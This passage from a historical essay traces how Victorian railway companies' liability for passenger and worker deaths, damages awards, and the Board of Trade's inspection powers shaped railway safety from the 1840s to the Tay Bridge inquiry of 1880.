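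The most famous award confirmed the Attorney General's fears about rich victims. In April 1860 a Great Northern train crashed at Hatfield, killing Mr Pym, a landowner with a wife, nine children and an income of almost £4,000 a year. He had made no will, so his eldest son inherited most of the property. In June 1861 the jury awarded the family £13,000: £1,000 to the widow, £1,500 to each of the eight younger children and nothing to the eldest son. An article on Dickens Journals Online reports that the chairmen of the main railways soon held a conference and planned to approach Parliament about the law.

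The Spectator took the companies' side. It argued that Pym's death had not destroyed his land, and that his younger children were poorer because of English inheritance law, just as they would have been if he had died of cholera. It also argued that a railway had to carry everyone and could not charge a rich man more for the extra risk. The magazine therefore wanted a legal maximum, for example one year's income. The point about fares is good, but that limit would also have hurt the poor, reducing the labourer's £250 in the table to £40.

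The writer in Dickens's magazine thought that the large damages for a rich passenger's death protected everyone else. A company had little to fear from a mechanic's death, but a crash that endangered the mechanic also endangered any wealthy man aboard. This was plausible when all classes travelled together. The stonemasons at Sonning, however, had been travelling on a goods train, which was unlikely to carry anyone as wealthy as Mr Pym.

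### Proving that the company was at fault

Passengers seldom knew why a train had crashed, and the widows of those killed knew even less. On 2 October 1841 an accident on the London and Brighton Railway near Haywards Heath injured a Dr Carpue and killed servants of his. In *Report of Professor Barlow on the Accident of the 2nd October, 1841*, Barlow describes setting out for Brighton four days later on official instructions, after arranging to meet the company's superintending engineer. Carpue's lawyers had no right to make a similar visit.

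Carpue sued, and the case came before Lord Denman and a jury in December 1842. Cuckfield Connections' *1842* (2020) reprints a newspaper report of the "important verdict" against the company. The case became a precedent, *Carpue v London and Brighton Railway* (1844). Because the company alone managed the engine and the line, the jury could infer carelessness from the accident itself unless the company explained what else had caused it. Carpue therefore did not have to find the defect. The rule did not help the servants' families, who had no claim because the deaths took place before 1846.

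From 1846 families could use the same inference, so a company that offered no explanation was likely to lose. But a company that had taken reasonable care could still win, as *Readhead v Midland Railway* (1869) showed. A passenger was hurt when a wheel broke because of a hidden flaw in its metal tyre that no inspection could have revealed. ICLR's *Readhead v The Midland Railway Co*, a law publisher's record of the first decision in 1867, gives the issue as the company's obligation over the "Roadworthiness of Carriage". The passenger lost that case and the appeal, so the victims of an accident that nobody could have prevented had to bear the loss themselves.

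A rail also snapped in the Hatfield crash, but in that case somebody had handled the rail and could have seen the cracks. It was an old rail, cracked at both ends, which the company had repaired and put back with its unworn side up.

Even a claim backed by strong evidence could end without a finding. In an action for the death of a M. Carati, reported in 1853, witnesses said that the train had been travelling at 40 miles an hour over decayed sleepers and loose bolts, and an engineer called that speed unsafe. The company then offered £3,000 and the trial stopped, so the jury never decided who had let the track decay. According to Dickens Journals Online, the company also settled five other claims from the same accident, which brought the total to £7,300. If it had made its offer before the trial, the public might not have heard the evidence about the track.

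## 1846 to 1900: what liability changed in the companies, and for whom

Supporters of the Fatal Accidents Act expected damages to make railway companies more careful. In April 1870 Hinde Palmer, a member of Parliament, called heavy damages "the great and almost the only guarantee" of passengers' safety, according to Hansard. His view can be partly tested, because the Board of Trade reported to Parliament each year what the companies paid injured passengers. Comparing passengers with railway workers provides a second test, because the workers faced many of the same dangers but the courts rejected their claims for most of the century.

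### What accidents cost the companies

In 1870 the companies paid £333,715 for personal injuries, according to Papers Past's *Bearing on Railways*, an 1871 newspaper article. The London and North Western paid £73,804 of this and the Great Northern £28,000. By 1875 the total had reached nearly £650,000, though that figure, from Oamaru Mail's *Railway Accidents and Losses*, includes lost and damaged property.

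These were small sums for the industry as a whole. The companies earned about £60 million a year in 1874, according to Hansard, so the 1875 total came to roughly 1 per cent of revenue. In 1886 a member named Channing told the Commons that compensation for injuries cost between a sixth of a penny and a halfpenny per train-mile. He put this at less than 1 per cent of working costs, which were between 2s. 6d. and a little over 3s. a mile, according to Hansard's *Bill 97 second reading*. His figures give a range of about 0.5 to 1.7 per cent, but they still support his point that compensation was "not a powerful weapon".

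Injury payments were a much heavier burden for some companies than for others. In the second half of 1875, a small line from London to Tilbury paid £14,060 for injuries, a third of its passenger receipts. The London and North Western could absorb its payments easily, but according to the Oamaru Mail they still cost its ordinary shareholders the equivalent of half a percentage point of dividend.

One crash could also distort a company's figures for a year. The London and Brighton company paid £47,457 for injuries in 1870, much of it probably because of a collision at New Cross. By April 1870 it had paid £45,000 to the victims, whose fares had totalled £16.

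### When a precaution paid for itself

A company that considered only money would adopt a safety measure if

C < (p₀ − p₁) × (D + L)

C is the yearly cost of the measure. The chance of an accident in a year is p₀ without the measure and p₁ with it. D is the compensation the company expects to pay after an accident, and L is its other losses, such as wrecked carriages and lost traffic. If the victims cannot sue, D is close to zero, and preventing an accident saves the company only L.

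Sir Henry Selwin-Ibbetson made a similar calculation in the Commons in 1873. He wanted the government to be able to impose the block system, which admits a train to a section of line only when the previous train has left it. The companies objected mainly to the expense, so he compared the cost of extending the system on two railways with the compensation those railways had paid in 1871. The table gives his figures from Hansard's *Railway accidents resolution*.

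| | Midland | Great Northern |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipping the remaining lines | £66,000 | £44,000 |
| Yearly interest on that cost at 5 per cent | £3,300 | £2,200 |
| Yearly maintenance | £55,550 | £17,724 |
| Total yearly cost | £58,850 | £19,924 |
| Compensation paid in 1871 | £46,670 | £24,190 |
| Yearly result | £12,180 loss | £4,266 gain |

The Great Northern's gain depends on an assumption that Selwin-Ibbetson did not mention, that the block system would end all compensation. The system could not have prevented a broken axle or a derailment. Inspectors blamed its absence for 32 of the 159 train accidents they investigated in 1871. If such accidents also made up a fifth of the Great Northern's compensation, the system would have saved about £4,900 a year in damages and cost almost £20,000. It would have paid only if it also saved about £15,000 in other losses. Selwin-Ibbetson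 believed that damage to rolling stock was enormous but admitted that nobody could calculate it from the accounts.

Some corrections to his figures strengthen his case. He counted the cost of maintaining the block system on the Great Northern's whole network, although the company had already done about two-fifths of the work, and collisions between trains probably cost more than the average accident. But his estimate of the running cost was far too low. In 1886 Sir Joseph Pease, who spoke for the railway directors, said he had heard that the block system cost the Great Northern about £120,000 a year to run. That was six times the 1873 estimate and far more than the company's compensation bill.

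The companies had nevertheless put the system on most of their double lines by then, so they must have had reasons besides damages. Pease gave one himself when he said it "facilitated the traffic".

Selwin-Ibbetson also compared two groups of companies. Six large ones, which had not generally adopted the block system, paid £312,512 in compensation in 1871, or about £50 per mile of line. Five others, which used it widely, paid £22,720, or about £14 a mile. The gap was much narrower in 1870, at £48 against £35, because the second group included the Brighton company, which was then paying compensation for New Cross. The comparison suggests that the block system reduced compensation, but it is poor evidence that compensation led companies to adopt it, because the group that paid more had been slower to do so.

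### Cheaper ways to reduce the bill

A company could also save money by paying less for each accident. The legal historian Rande Kostal, quoted in Shiels (2015), *The Tay Bridge disaster and the major personal injury claim*, found that passengers generally won their cases and that the companies passionately opposed this branch of the law.

The companies often settled because they expected to lose in court. Denison, a member who spoke for them in the 1870 debate, said they paid many claims they believed fraudulent because losing before a jury would mean paying both sides' legal costs.

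The Tay Bridge claims show how the bargaining worked. The bridge collapsed under a North British Railway train on 28 December 1879, killing everyone aboard. The largest claim was for the death of David Jobson, a Dundee merchant who left a widow and five children. His family's lawyer first asked for £20,000 and by July 1880 was ready to recommend £8,000. The company secretary then asked for the rent of Jobson's house, the number of his servants and six years of his income-tax returns. These showed an income of £400 a year, and the secretary argued that £3,500 should be enough because it would yield £175 a year for ever. The directors wanted to avoid litigation, and in December the two sides agreed on £5,400.

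No claim from the disaster reached a court. Shiels suggests that the company settled to protect its reputation, since it could hardly invite the public onto a new bridge while fighting bereaved families. But after settling most of the claims, it asked a charitable relief fund to return the £500 the company had donated.

When companies did contest a claim, they often disputed the injury. In July 1870 The Spectator's *Compensation for Railway Accidents* described cases in which a company's medical witnesses supported the defence that the claimant had been seriously ill before the crash. The magazine mocked this defence, joking that the victim ought to compensate the company for the stimulus to his health. Denison complained of an organised system of fraud by claimants. Both complaints were probably justified in some cases, because a jury could not easily check either side's account of the claimant's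 health.

The companies also wanted Parliament to limit damages. In 1852 one critic of the law, whose complaint Dickens Journals Online reprints, pointed out that a carrier did not have to pay for lost gold or silk unless the owner had paid extra to send it, while a railway might owe £20,000 for a Lord Chancellor who had bought an ordinary ticket. In 1867 a royal commission proposed what was in effect strict liability with a cap. Companies would pay for every injury that was not the passenger's own fault, and in return the law would set a maximum payment.

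The select committee that followed the 1870 debate proposed better terms for the companies. It preferred to replace juries with a special tribunal of legal, engineering and medical experts. If juries remained, it wanted to cap damages at £1,000 for a first-class passenger, £500 for second class and £300 for third, though passengers could insure themselves for more. Claimants would still have to prove negligence.

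The Spectator agreed that juries were bad at calculating damages. In one case ten jurors had proposed £1,000 and two had proposed £500, so they took the average and awarded £916. But the magazine objected that the caps would take away a right and give the public nothing in return. The New Cross accident had led to about eighty claims and cost the company £50,000. If all the victims had been in third class, the proposed limit would have kept the total below £24,000, however careless the company had been.

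In February 1871 the president of the Board of Trade said he was not prepared to introduce a bill on the committee's recommendations, according to Hansard. Kostal found that the main rules on accidents stayed in place until at least 1875.

The companies got a cap on claims from some of their poorest passengers. Several Acts of the 1860s required railways in London to run cheap trains for workmen and limited compensation on those tickets to £100. According to Hansard, the Earl of Zetland tried to remove one of these limits from a bill in June 1866, and the Duke of Richmond defended it as beneficial to mechanics. Other London companies later offered to run workmen's trains in exchange for the same limit. Passengers may have valued the cheap fares more than the right to claim over £100, but a crash on one of these trains would cost the company much less than a crash on an ordinary train.

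From 1849 passengers could also buy their own accident insurance, which the Railway Passengers Assurance Company sold along with railway tickets. Such a policy could pay a family without an argument about negligence, but it gave the railway no reason to be careful, because the passenger paid the premium.

### Fires from engine sparks

Railway interests limited their liability for fires more successfully. In 1836 the engineer George Stephenson told a Lords committee that in the previous dry summer the Leicester and Swannington Railway had posted men along the line in case its engines set the cornfields alight. A farmhouse and several other buildings still caught fire, and Stephenson, as a shareholder, had to pay part of the damages. *Railway Sparks* (Wilde, 2019) traces how the companies later escaped most of this cost.

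At first, the courts held that a company could show reasonable care only by fitting its engines with spark arresters, which caught sparks before they reached the open air. In the 1860s the courts decided that Parliament's authority to run locomotives protected a railway from strict liability, but farmers could still sue for negligence. The companies therefore tried to persuade judges that a careful railway did not always need an arrester, and in Wilde's words they "relentlessly chipped away" at the rule.

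When farmers' supporters tried to impose strict liability by statute, railway interests in Parliament blocked the more demanding proposals. Only the Railway Fires Act of 1905 passed, and it limited payments for burnt crops to £100. The economist Ronald Coase later took this as evidence that Parliament had deliberately spared the railways. The legal historian Brian Simpson replied that judges had created the companies' defence and that Parliament's inaction did not amount to approval. Wilde's reading of the debates partly supports Coase, because the speakers were keenly aware that the existing law suited the railways.

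There was also a reasonable economic argument against strict liability. A farmer who could count on the full price of burnt hay would have no reason to stop growing it beside the track. The argument is weaker for a farmhouse that predated the railway, and it doesn't account for the company's ability to fit a spark arrester. The fire problem was still unsolved when British Rail ran its last main-line steam train in August 1968. Stronger liability might have produced better arresters, though coal-burning engines would probably have caused some fires anyway.

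### Workers who could not sue

The rule that kept railway workers out of court began with *Priestley v Fowler* (1837), a case about a butcher's van. In May 1835 Thomas Fowler, a butcher in Market Deeping, sent his nineteen-year-old servant Charles Priestley out with a load of goods, although another servant had warned Fowler that the van was overloaded. An axle broke, and the crash fractured Priestley's thigh. Munsell (2025) recounts in *Bad Precedent* that a jury awarded Priestley £100, but that Lord Abinger, the senior judge of the Court of Exchequer, ruled against him.

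Abinger thought Priestley probably knew the condition of the van better than his master did. He also feared that a right to sue would make servants less watchful of one another. Later judges developed his decision into the rule of common employment, which barred workers from suing their employer over any fellow worker's mistake. In *Hutchinson v York, Newcastle and Berwick Railway* (1850), the Court of Exchequer applied the rule to a railway worker who died when two of the company's trains collided. His family's claim failed, although the family of a passenger killed by the same carelessness could have recovered damages. Abinger's reasoning, which made some sense for two men loading a van, made very little for a guard whose life depended on a signalman several miles away.

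In *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere*, Esbester (2006) reports Kostal's argument that such decisions removed the companies' financial incentive to protect their staff. If so, passengers' safety should have improved faster than workers', but the surviving figures do not count the same things in every year.

| Year | Passengers killed | Workers killed | Deaths counted |
|---|---|---|---|
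| 1856 | 27 | 142 | All reported, including contractors' workers |
| 1870 | 90 | 115 | All reported, including contractors' workers |
| 1874 | 76 | 46 | Apparently train accidents only |
| 1884 | 31 | 13 | Apparently train accidents only |
| 1899 | No comparable figure | 582 | All reported worker deaths |

The figures for 1856 come from the Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways*. They and the 1870 figures greatly understate workers' deaths. In 1886 A. J. Mundella, president of the Board of Trade, told the Commons that 6,584 railway workers had died in the previous eleven years, or about 600 a year. This fivefold rise since 1870 came largely from better reporting, because an Act of 1871 required companies to report staff accidents. Some companies still failed to report them, and in the 1873 debate one member said that companies seldom did and that the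 £20 penalty was too small to make them.

A company's own records avoid part of this problem. An accident register of the North Eastern Railway for 1860 to 1865 lists 629 casualties, of whom 329 were staff and 190 were passengers, according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*.

Deaths in train accidents generally fell among both passengers and workers between 1874 and 1884, though they varied a good deal from year to year, with only 17 passenger deaths in 1875. One would expect this if companies improved signals and brakes to protect passengers, because the same equipment protected the driver and guard. But most workers who died were killed outside train accidents. Many were coupling wagons, moving them around a yard or walking on the line, where no passenger was at risk. Mundella put the workforce at 350,000 to 400,000, so about one worker in 600 died each year.

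In 1886 Channing compared two safety devices. Companies were prepared to spend £3 10s. on electric communication to reassure first-class passengers who feared a murderer in their carriage. They had not generally adopted a safer coupling that reportedly cost £1 a wagon and would have saved men from stepping between the buffers. Channing was arguing for a bill and may have chosen a price that suited his case, since the cost across a large fleet would have been considerable. Still, the difference is what the formula predicts when one group can claim damages and the other cannot.

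Liability was not the only difference between passengers and workers. Shunting wagons would have been more dangerous than sitting in a carriage whatever the law, and the block system could not protect a man caught between two buffers. Newspapers, inspectors and members of Parliament also gave passengers much more attention than they gave a single death in a goods yard. Mundella said that casualties among workers had fallen steadily for eleven years, although common employment still barred most of their claims for the first half of that period. Something other than damages must therefore have made at least part of the work safer.

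### Compensation for workers, 1880 to 1900

Selwin-Ibbetson argued in 1873 that giving workers a right to compensation would raise the companies' costs so much that directors would adopt safety equipment in their own interest. Parliament tried this in stages. The Employers' Liability Act 1880 let workers sue over defective equipment or a negligent supervisor. On railways, it also covered the negligence of anyone in charge of signals, points, an engine or a train, so a family in the Hutchinsons' position could now claim. But workers still had to prove negligence, and the Act limited damages to three years' earnings.

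The Workmen's Compensation Act 1897 removed the need to prove negligence. Employers now had to pay for most injuries at work, including those caused by a fellow worker. If a worker died leaving dependants, the family received three years' earnings, with a minimum of £150 and a maximum of £300. The doctrine of common employment still applied to ordinary negligence claims until Parliament abolished it in 1948.

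The 1897 Act had a large effect on the accounts. In 1898, which Esbester treats as the last full year before the Act took effect, the Great Western paid just under £8,600 in compensation to passengers and workers together. In 1913 it paid almost £32,000 to workers and about £5,100 to passengers.

The effect on safety is much harder to find. The Board of Trade widened its definition of a reportable accident in 1895 and again in 1906, so injury totals from before and after the Act are not comparable. The maximum payment for a death was also low. If all 582 workers killed in 1899 had left families entitled to £300, the companies would have paid £174,600, or about 0.3 per cent of even their 1874 revenue. Payments for injuries would have added to this, but a company could still find it cheaper to compensate workers than to refit its wagons.

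Parliament also regulated safety directly, alongside compensation. The Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act 1900 allowed the Board of Trade to make safety rules for railway work. Inspectors could enter a railway to check whether the company was obeying these rules (Irish Statute Book, *Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act, 1900*, 1900). Companies also had to report injuries to their staff on private sidings connected to their lines.

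The companies had already persuaded Parliament to weaken the bill, and then they delayed the rules. Officials recognised in 1900 that wagon brakes needed to change, but the rules did not appear until 1911, and the largest owners had up to twenty years to comply. In 1913 the companies began a "Safety Movement", which used articles and photographs to teach workers safer habits. It needed no expensive equipment, and Esbester interprets it as an attempt to forestall legislation. By then the companies also faced growing compensation costs, which may have encouraged the movement too.

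### Why damages were not enough

The most direct evidence about the companies' motives comes from people who dealt with them. In 1869 Colonel Yolland, the inspector who had criticised the neglect at Walton Junction, reported that railway managers were "perfectly aware" of risks to the public that they could greatly reduce. According to Hansard, he thought they lacked either the will or the power to act. By then the companies had been liable for passengers' deaths for 23 years. Selwin-Ibbetson said that after a debate in 1871, one or two directors had told him that colleagues who wanted the block system had lost the argument over its expense. The publicity from that debate had strengthened their position, although the companies' liability for damages had not changed.

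Liability may have delayed regulation. In the 1870 debate a minister, George Shaw-Lefevre, said that the Board of Trade had refused to impose the block system because it preferred to hold companies responsible for the consequences of their own management. Viscount Bury made a similar argument in the Lords in 1877, citing the Fatal Accidents Act as part of this policy. According to Hansard, he feared that government orders would divide responsibility and increase danger. He pointed out that train accidents had caused only 155 deaths in about 1,863 million passenger journeys between 1872 and 1875.

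Damages probably did make companies more careful with passengers, especially small companies that a single crash could cripple. The companies campaigned hard for limits on the payments, which evidently mattered to them. But no surviving figures separate the effect of damages from that of inspection, publicity and the commercial benefits of better signalling. The evidence about workers is somewhat stronger, because companies were slow to pay for equipment that protected only people who could not sue. They still did not buy it quickly after the 1897 Act introduced modest payments for workers.

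## 1871 to 1889: how recommendations gained force

After the second crash at Walton Junction in 1867, Colonel Yolland asked whether the Board of Trade should keep investigating accidents if companies could ignore the results. Parliament first responded by strengthening the investigations. An Act of 1871 gave inspectors a legal right to question railway staff and see the companies' papers. Acts of 1873 and 1878 made companies disclose how far they had adopted the equipment that inspectors recommended. Parliament did not let the Board order companies to install it until August 1889, eleven weeks after runaway carriages killed about eighty people near Armagh.

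### What the 1871 Act let inspectors do

The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* (Irish Statute Book), which became law on 14 August, required companies to tell the Board about any accident that killed or injured "any person whomsoever". They also had to report every collision involving a passenger train and every derailment of one, even if nobody was hurt. The 1845 derailment of luggage trucks near Bridgewater, which happened without the Board's knowledge, would still not have counted automatically, but the Board could now easily add other kinds of accident if they were likely to cause death or injury. Companies had to send notice by the earliest practicable post, or by telegraph for any class of accident the Board chose.

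Inspectors no longer needed a company's goodwill to question its staff. They could summon any manager or employee, demand answers and make the company produce its books and papers. A witness who refused without a reasonable excuse faced a fine of up to £10, and the fine for withholding a document was up to £10 a day. If a person obstructed the inquiry, an inspector could detain him until magistrates could deal with him.

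For the most serious accidents, the Board could order a formal investigation in open court. A judge or magistrate might preside with an inspector's help, or a lawyer or engineer might assist the inspector. The court could put witnesses on oath and summon people who did not work for a railway, such as the maker of a broken axle. The Board preferred its older, more flexible inquiries. Shiels (2022), in *A Conflict of Interest at the Tay Bridge Disaster Inquiry*, notes that after the Tay Bridge inquiry of 1880, no government used the formal procedure again for almost ninety years.

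Every report, formal or not, had to state the causes of the accident, and the Board had to publish it. A minister therefore had no right to suppress a finding that embarrassed a company or the Board itself.

The clause of the *Regulation of Railways Act* that provided for inspectors also barred them from exercising "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company". An inspector could make a company hand over its record of a signalman's hours and report that the man had worked too long, but could not shorten his next shift. Even so, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which now regulates the industry, describes the Act as the generally accepted foundation of the modern inspectorate. The official amended text shows that the Act remained in force in Great Britain until May 1997.

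### Inquests and claims for damages

In December 1870 Yolland investigated a fatal collision at Brockley Whins, near Newcastle. He thought the company's management "wholly to blame" and wrote that he had first drawn attention to the danger nearly fifteen years earlier. The coroner's jury had instead criticised a railwayman for something that was part of his duty. According to the essay *Is Lawrence Lessig's concept of "code v law" anticipated by the development*, Yolland called inquests "singularly ill calculated to ascertain the real causes of railway accidents" and said they sometimes helped a company by "concealing the mismanagement of the company from the public".

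The 1871 Act offered a partial remedy. A coroner could ask the Board in writing for an inspector, or another expert, to sit with him as an assessor. The assessor also reported to the Board, which had to publish the report, so the public would get a technical explanation even if the jury misunderstood the evidence. But an assessor sat only if the coroner asked for one, and the coroner who had refused to call Captain Laffan as a witness twenty years earlier would have been unlikely to ask for him as an assessor.

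The 1871 Act had no rule on whether a victim's lawyer could use an inspector's report, or the evidence behind it, in a claim for damages. The 1842 Act had kept companies' accident returns out of court, but the 1871 Act did not similarly protect inspectors' reports or what witnesses told inspectors. The essay on signalling states that evidence given to an inspector cannot be used in court, but its author could not find a statute to that effect. If such a rule existed, it must have come from judges or custom.

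A judge might well have refused to let a jury read the report, because the inspector had not seen the accident and the people who had could testify. The report was still valuable to a claimant because it was public, explained the cause, and could show a lawyer which employees to call and what to ask them. In 1874 Lord Houghton complained in the Lords that the Board's papers printed the names of drivers and guards who might be blameless, which "made the men nervous", according to Hansard.

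Those men had some reason to be nervous. The Act compelled them to answer inspectors' questions unless they had a reasonable excuse, but it did not say whether fear of a manslaughter charge counted as one. It also offered no legal protection to those who told the truth.

### How advice reached the companies

The inspectors spent much of the next two decades recommending three safety measures.

The block system replaced a method that separated trains by time. Staff held a train for five minutes after the previous one had left, and for the next five minutes they let trains go with a warning. After ten minutes they gave a clear signal, even though the first train might have broken down around the next bend. Under the block system, the next train waited until the signalman at the far end of the section telegraphed that the whole of the previous train had passed him. He checked this by looking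 for the red lamp on its last vehicle.

Interlocking helped prevent mistakes at junctions. A signal for the main line should show clear only when the points are set for the main line, and early railways relied on a rule book to ensure this. John Saxby demonstrated the first interlocking device in 1856. In one common form, each lever moved a notched metal bar, and a small metal block sat between two bars. Pulling one lever pushed the block into a notch in the other bar, which locked the other lever.

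Continuous brakes acted on every vehicle, whereas older trains had relied on the engine's brakes and on guards turning handbrakes. The cheaper versions were not automatic. In a simple vacuum brake, the engine drew air out of a pipe to apply the brakes, so carriages that separated from the engine lost their brakes. In an automatic vacuum brake, the vacuum held the brakes off, so they came on if the pipe broke or was disconnected.

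An inspector usually recommended one of these measures for a particular place. In June 1877, for example, the Board sent the Great Western printed copies of a report in which Captain Tyler urged block working throughout a section that carried traffic between Oxford and Birmingham. Tyler added that he understood the company intended to do this, according to the reports collected in the Board of Trade's *Accident Blackburn 11 March 1877*. A company that promised an improvement before the inspector finished writing could therefore appear in the published report as already dealing with the problem.

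Reports on single accidents became more persuasive as they accumulated. In July 1879 Earl De La Warr told the Lords that inspectors had investigated 1,234 accidents between 1870 and 1876, and that continuous brakes might have prevented 952 of them or materially reduced their effects. The 952 is a generous count, since it includes crashes that brakes might only have made less severe. But Hansard shows how a member of Parliament could use the inspectors' combined findings to challenge the whole industry, even though a company could dismiss any one report as a local matter.

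The Board also sent circulars to every company, and used them to recommend the block system in 1854 and probably again in 1868 and 1869. But according to Hansard, a return presented in 1872 showed the system on only about 4,500 of the country's 15,000 miles of railway, with another 187 miles in progress. Earl Cowper replied that those miles included the most crowded lines and that companies had done much more in the last few years than before.

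Directors disliked the publicity. Houghton, whom a fellow peer teased for being a railway director, thought a Board circular of 1873 had done "considerable harm" by making accidents so prominent. That July, Mr Goldsmid told the Commons that the constant pressure on companies ought to cease. According to Hansard, he also said that the companies had introduced the block system very extensively on Tyler's recommendation, which suggests the pressure had worked.

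### The returns of 1873

Parliament increased that pressure by making companies report on their signalling. Irish Statute Book's *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, & C.) 1873* required each company to send the Board a return by 15 February every year, with a penalty of up to £5 for each day's delay. The company had to list its junctions, crossings and sidings, state how many did and did not meet the "usual requirements of the Inspecting Officers", and give the number of miles it worked by each kind of block system. The inspectors' signal requirements bound companies only when they opened something new, but the returns made them a standard for comparing old lines too.

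The Board also gained more control over new works. From 1871 its power to postpone openings extended to stations, junctions and level crossings added to an existing passenger line. Under the 1873 Act it could renew a postponement each month without paying for another inspection, until the company said it had done what the inspector asked.

The table shows how much interlocking the companies reported. The essay on signalling supplies the national figures, and Hansard those for ten large companies.

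| Year | Places counted | Share interlocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1873 | About 26,000 connections on passenger lines | 40% |
| 1873 | Points on the lines of ten large companies | 29% to 40% |
| 1876 | Points on the lines of the same ten companies | 75% |
| 1880 | 7,144 stations | 56% |
| 1889 | 38,765 connections on passenger lines | 90% |

The 1880 figure includes small companies and counts stations instead of separate connections, so it is not evidence of a decline. The rise from 1873 to 1889 is large on any measure, and new construction alone cannot explain it. The number of connections without interlocking fell from about 15,600 in 1873 to 3,861 in 1889. The companies had therefore equipped or removed at least 11,700 old connections, most of which they could legally have left alone. Some of this work was probably part of larger rebuilding schemes that needed the Board's approval.

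Lord Henniker, speaking for the government in April 1878, credited the returns with making railways safer. Train accidents had fallen from 251 in 1873 to 182 in 1877 while traffic grew. By his passenger numbers, the rate fell from one accident per 1.8 million journeys to about one per 3 million. But he started from a bad year. De La Warr had told the Lords in 1874 that accidents rose by 44 per cent in 1872, to 246, which implies only about 170 in 1871. Part of that rise may reflect the wider duty to report, so neither comparison is very reliable.

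The returns could not make a company use a safer method it already knew about. Two trains collided head-on in 1874 on the single line between Norwich and Brundall, killing 25 people. Railway employees decided which train should go first by exchanging telegrams, and a clerk sent an order before the inspector had signed it. Other railways already used a safer system in which a driver could not enter a single line without a wooden or metal staff, or a ticket from a box that only the staff would open.

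### The case against compulsion

Many opponents of compulsory safety equipment admitted that the equipment worked. They objected to the effect a legal order would have on the companies, and their argument was a serious one.

In 1873 Lord Buckhurst, soon to become Earl De La Warr, introduced a bill to require the block system and interlocking on all new railways, and on every railway from 1 January 1878. The Lords sent it to a select committee under the Duke of Somerset. The committee advised against legislating that year, because the companies were already doing much and would do more, and recommended the returns instead.

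Like Peel in 1842, it feared that companies under orders "might rest content with fulfilling the requirements of the law" and spend less on other improvements. It agreed with the select committee of 1870 that improvements should come from the people who managed the railways. Buckhurst's bill of 1873, for example, would have made a list of devices compulsory but left out automatic brakes. Under it, a company could have spent its money on signals, obeyed the law and had a good excuse for doing nothing about its brakes.

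An order might also preserve a bad design. At Abbots Ripton in 1876, on a night of heavy snow, an express ran past signals into a coal train, and a second express then hit the wreckage. The signalmen had moved their levers to danger and the interlocking had worked, but witnesses agreed that the signals were showing white lights, which then meant the line was clear. If the law had specified that equipment three years earlier, engineers might have found it harder to change.

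Uniform rules would also have wasted money on quiet lines. Houghton objected to imposing the block system where only two or three trains ran each day. He thought it would force companies to run fewer and slower trains on busy lines, and he believed passengers were content to accept a small risk for speed. Cowper added that some companies would need new powers to buy land before they could install the equipment.

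In April 1877, Viscount Bury said the Board could learn about railway management only from railway managers, so it would become their "mere mouthpiece" unless the state took over the lines. According to Hansard, he drew on evidence from Tyler, who thought it would be extremely unwise to make the Board choose between rival brakes. Tyler also warned that if companies could appeal to a tribunal over safety improvements, they would lose their sense of responsibility and invention would suffer. Tyler's opinion deserved particular weight because he had spent years urging companies to adopt the equipment.

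The royal commission on railway accidents, appointed in 1874, could not settle the matter. After asking about 40,000 questions, it reported that Parliament would be very unwise to interfere in the details of management, but it also made recommendations that Bury considered direct interference. Only four commissioners signed without comment. De La Warr, the chairman, wrote a separate report, and another member refused to sign anything. In April 1877, according to Hansard, the government said it would ask the companies what they would do voluntarily before deciding on legislation.

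Supporters of compulsion doubted that companies would act on the responsibility they wanted to keep. De La Warr argued that directors' interests differed from the public's because directors had to pay a dividend. Earl Grey said that it was their habit to issue excellent rules and then "wink at their being set aside". In the Commons, Selwin-Ibbetson pointed out that the government was already legislating for passengers' convenience, so it could hardly claim to be unable to interfere for their safety (Hansard).

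The argument also assumed that a company would feel less responsible once it had a legal duty, but a company ordered to fit brakes could still have to pay damages if it failed to maintain them. As a compromise, Bury himself suggested that Parliament put the necessary requirements into an Act and let the Board excuse companies from those that did not suit their lines.

### The dispute over brakes

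Voluntary adoption met its hardest test with brakes. In August 1877 the Board told companies that a satisfactory continuous brake had to work instantly under the control of the driver and guards, apply itself in an accident, act on every vehicle, be in daily use and be made of durable materials. According to Hansard, the president of the Board said in January 1878 that he was waiting for the companies' answer and hoped it would make legislation unnecessary.

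Parliament instead required more returns. The 1878 Act made companies report twice a year on whether their brakes met each condition, how many vehicles had none, and every time a brake had failed to work. Lord Carlingford said this would keep Houghton and "other Railway potentates" under the eye of the public. He hoped "some direct measure of coercion" would not be necessary.

The first results were discouraging. In December 1878 a minister told the Commons that most carriages fitted with brakes that year were given types that did not meet the Board's conditions. One company had complied fully and others in part, but Hansard records that the Board had no reason to believe the companies were "taking active measures" to comply. The following summer the London and North Western was still using a chain brake that appeared to be neither automatic nor continuous throughout the train.

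Publicity probably worked less well for brakes than for interlocking because companies exchanged carriages. A company could interlock its own junctions and benefit immediately, whatever its neighbours did. But if it chose a different brake from its neighbours, the brakes might not work together on a mixed train, so somebody had to bring about an agreement. A company that had already fitted thousands of vehicles would also lose money by changing. According to Hansard, a member asked the Board in July 1878 to organise a competitive trial. The president replied that starting one was not within its functions, but that he would help if the companies arranged it themselves.

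### The Tay Bridge

On 28 December 1879 the central part of the Tay Bridge fell in a storm, taking a train with it. Major-General Hutchinson, one of the inspectors, had examined the bridge in 1878 and passed it for traffic. The collapse therefore tested the claim that safety was better left to engineers than to a government office.

The Board ordered a formal investigation under the 1871 Act. The three investigators were Henry Rothery, a lawyer who investigated shipwrecks, William Barlow, the president of the engineers' professional body, and Colonel Yolland, by then chief inspector. They reached Dundee within a week. All three concluded that the bracing between the iron columns had been too weak to withstand the gale, but they disagreed about what to publish. Rothery wrote that the bridge was "badly designed, badly constructed and badly maintained" and laid most of the blame on its engineer,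 Sir Thomas Bouch. Yolland and Barlow thought their legal duty was only to report the causes and circumstances, and wrote a separate report that blamed nobody by name.

*The Tay Bridge Reports*, a July 1880 article in The Spectator, strongly preferred Rothery's version. It argued that a contractor might go on using poor iron after a report criticised the iron, but would think again if he expected a report to name him. This is a good argument for deterrence, but the article ignored the risk that witnesses would then say less.

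Yolland also had a personal reason for caution. In October 1869 Bouch had asked him whether to allow for wind on open lattice girders with spans of up to 200 feet, so that he could act "in accordance with the views of the Board of Trade". Yolland replied three days later that the Board did not take wind into account for such spans. According to *Court of Inquiry Findings*, Bouch later lengthened the main spans, eleven to 245 feet and two to 227, to save the cost of a pier. Yolland's advice did not cover spans of that length, but he was still helping to judge a design on which he had advised.

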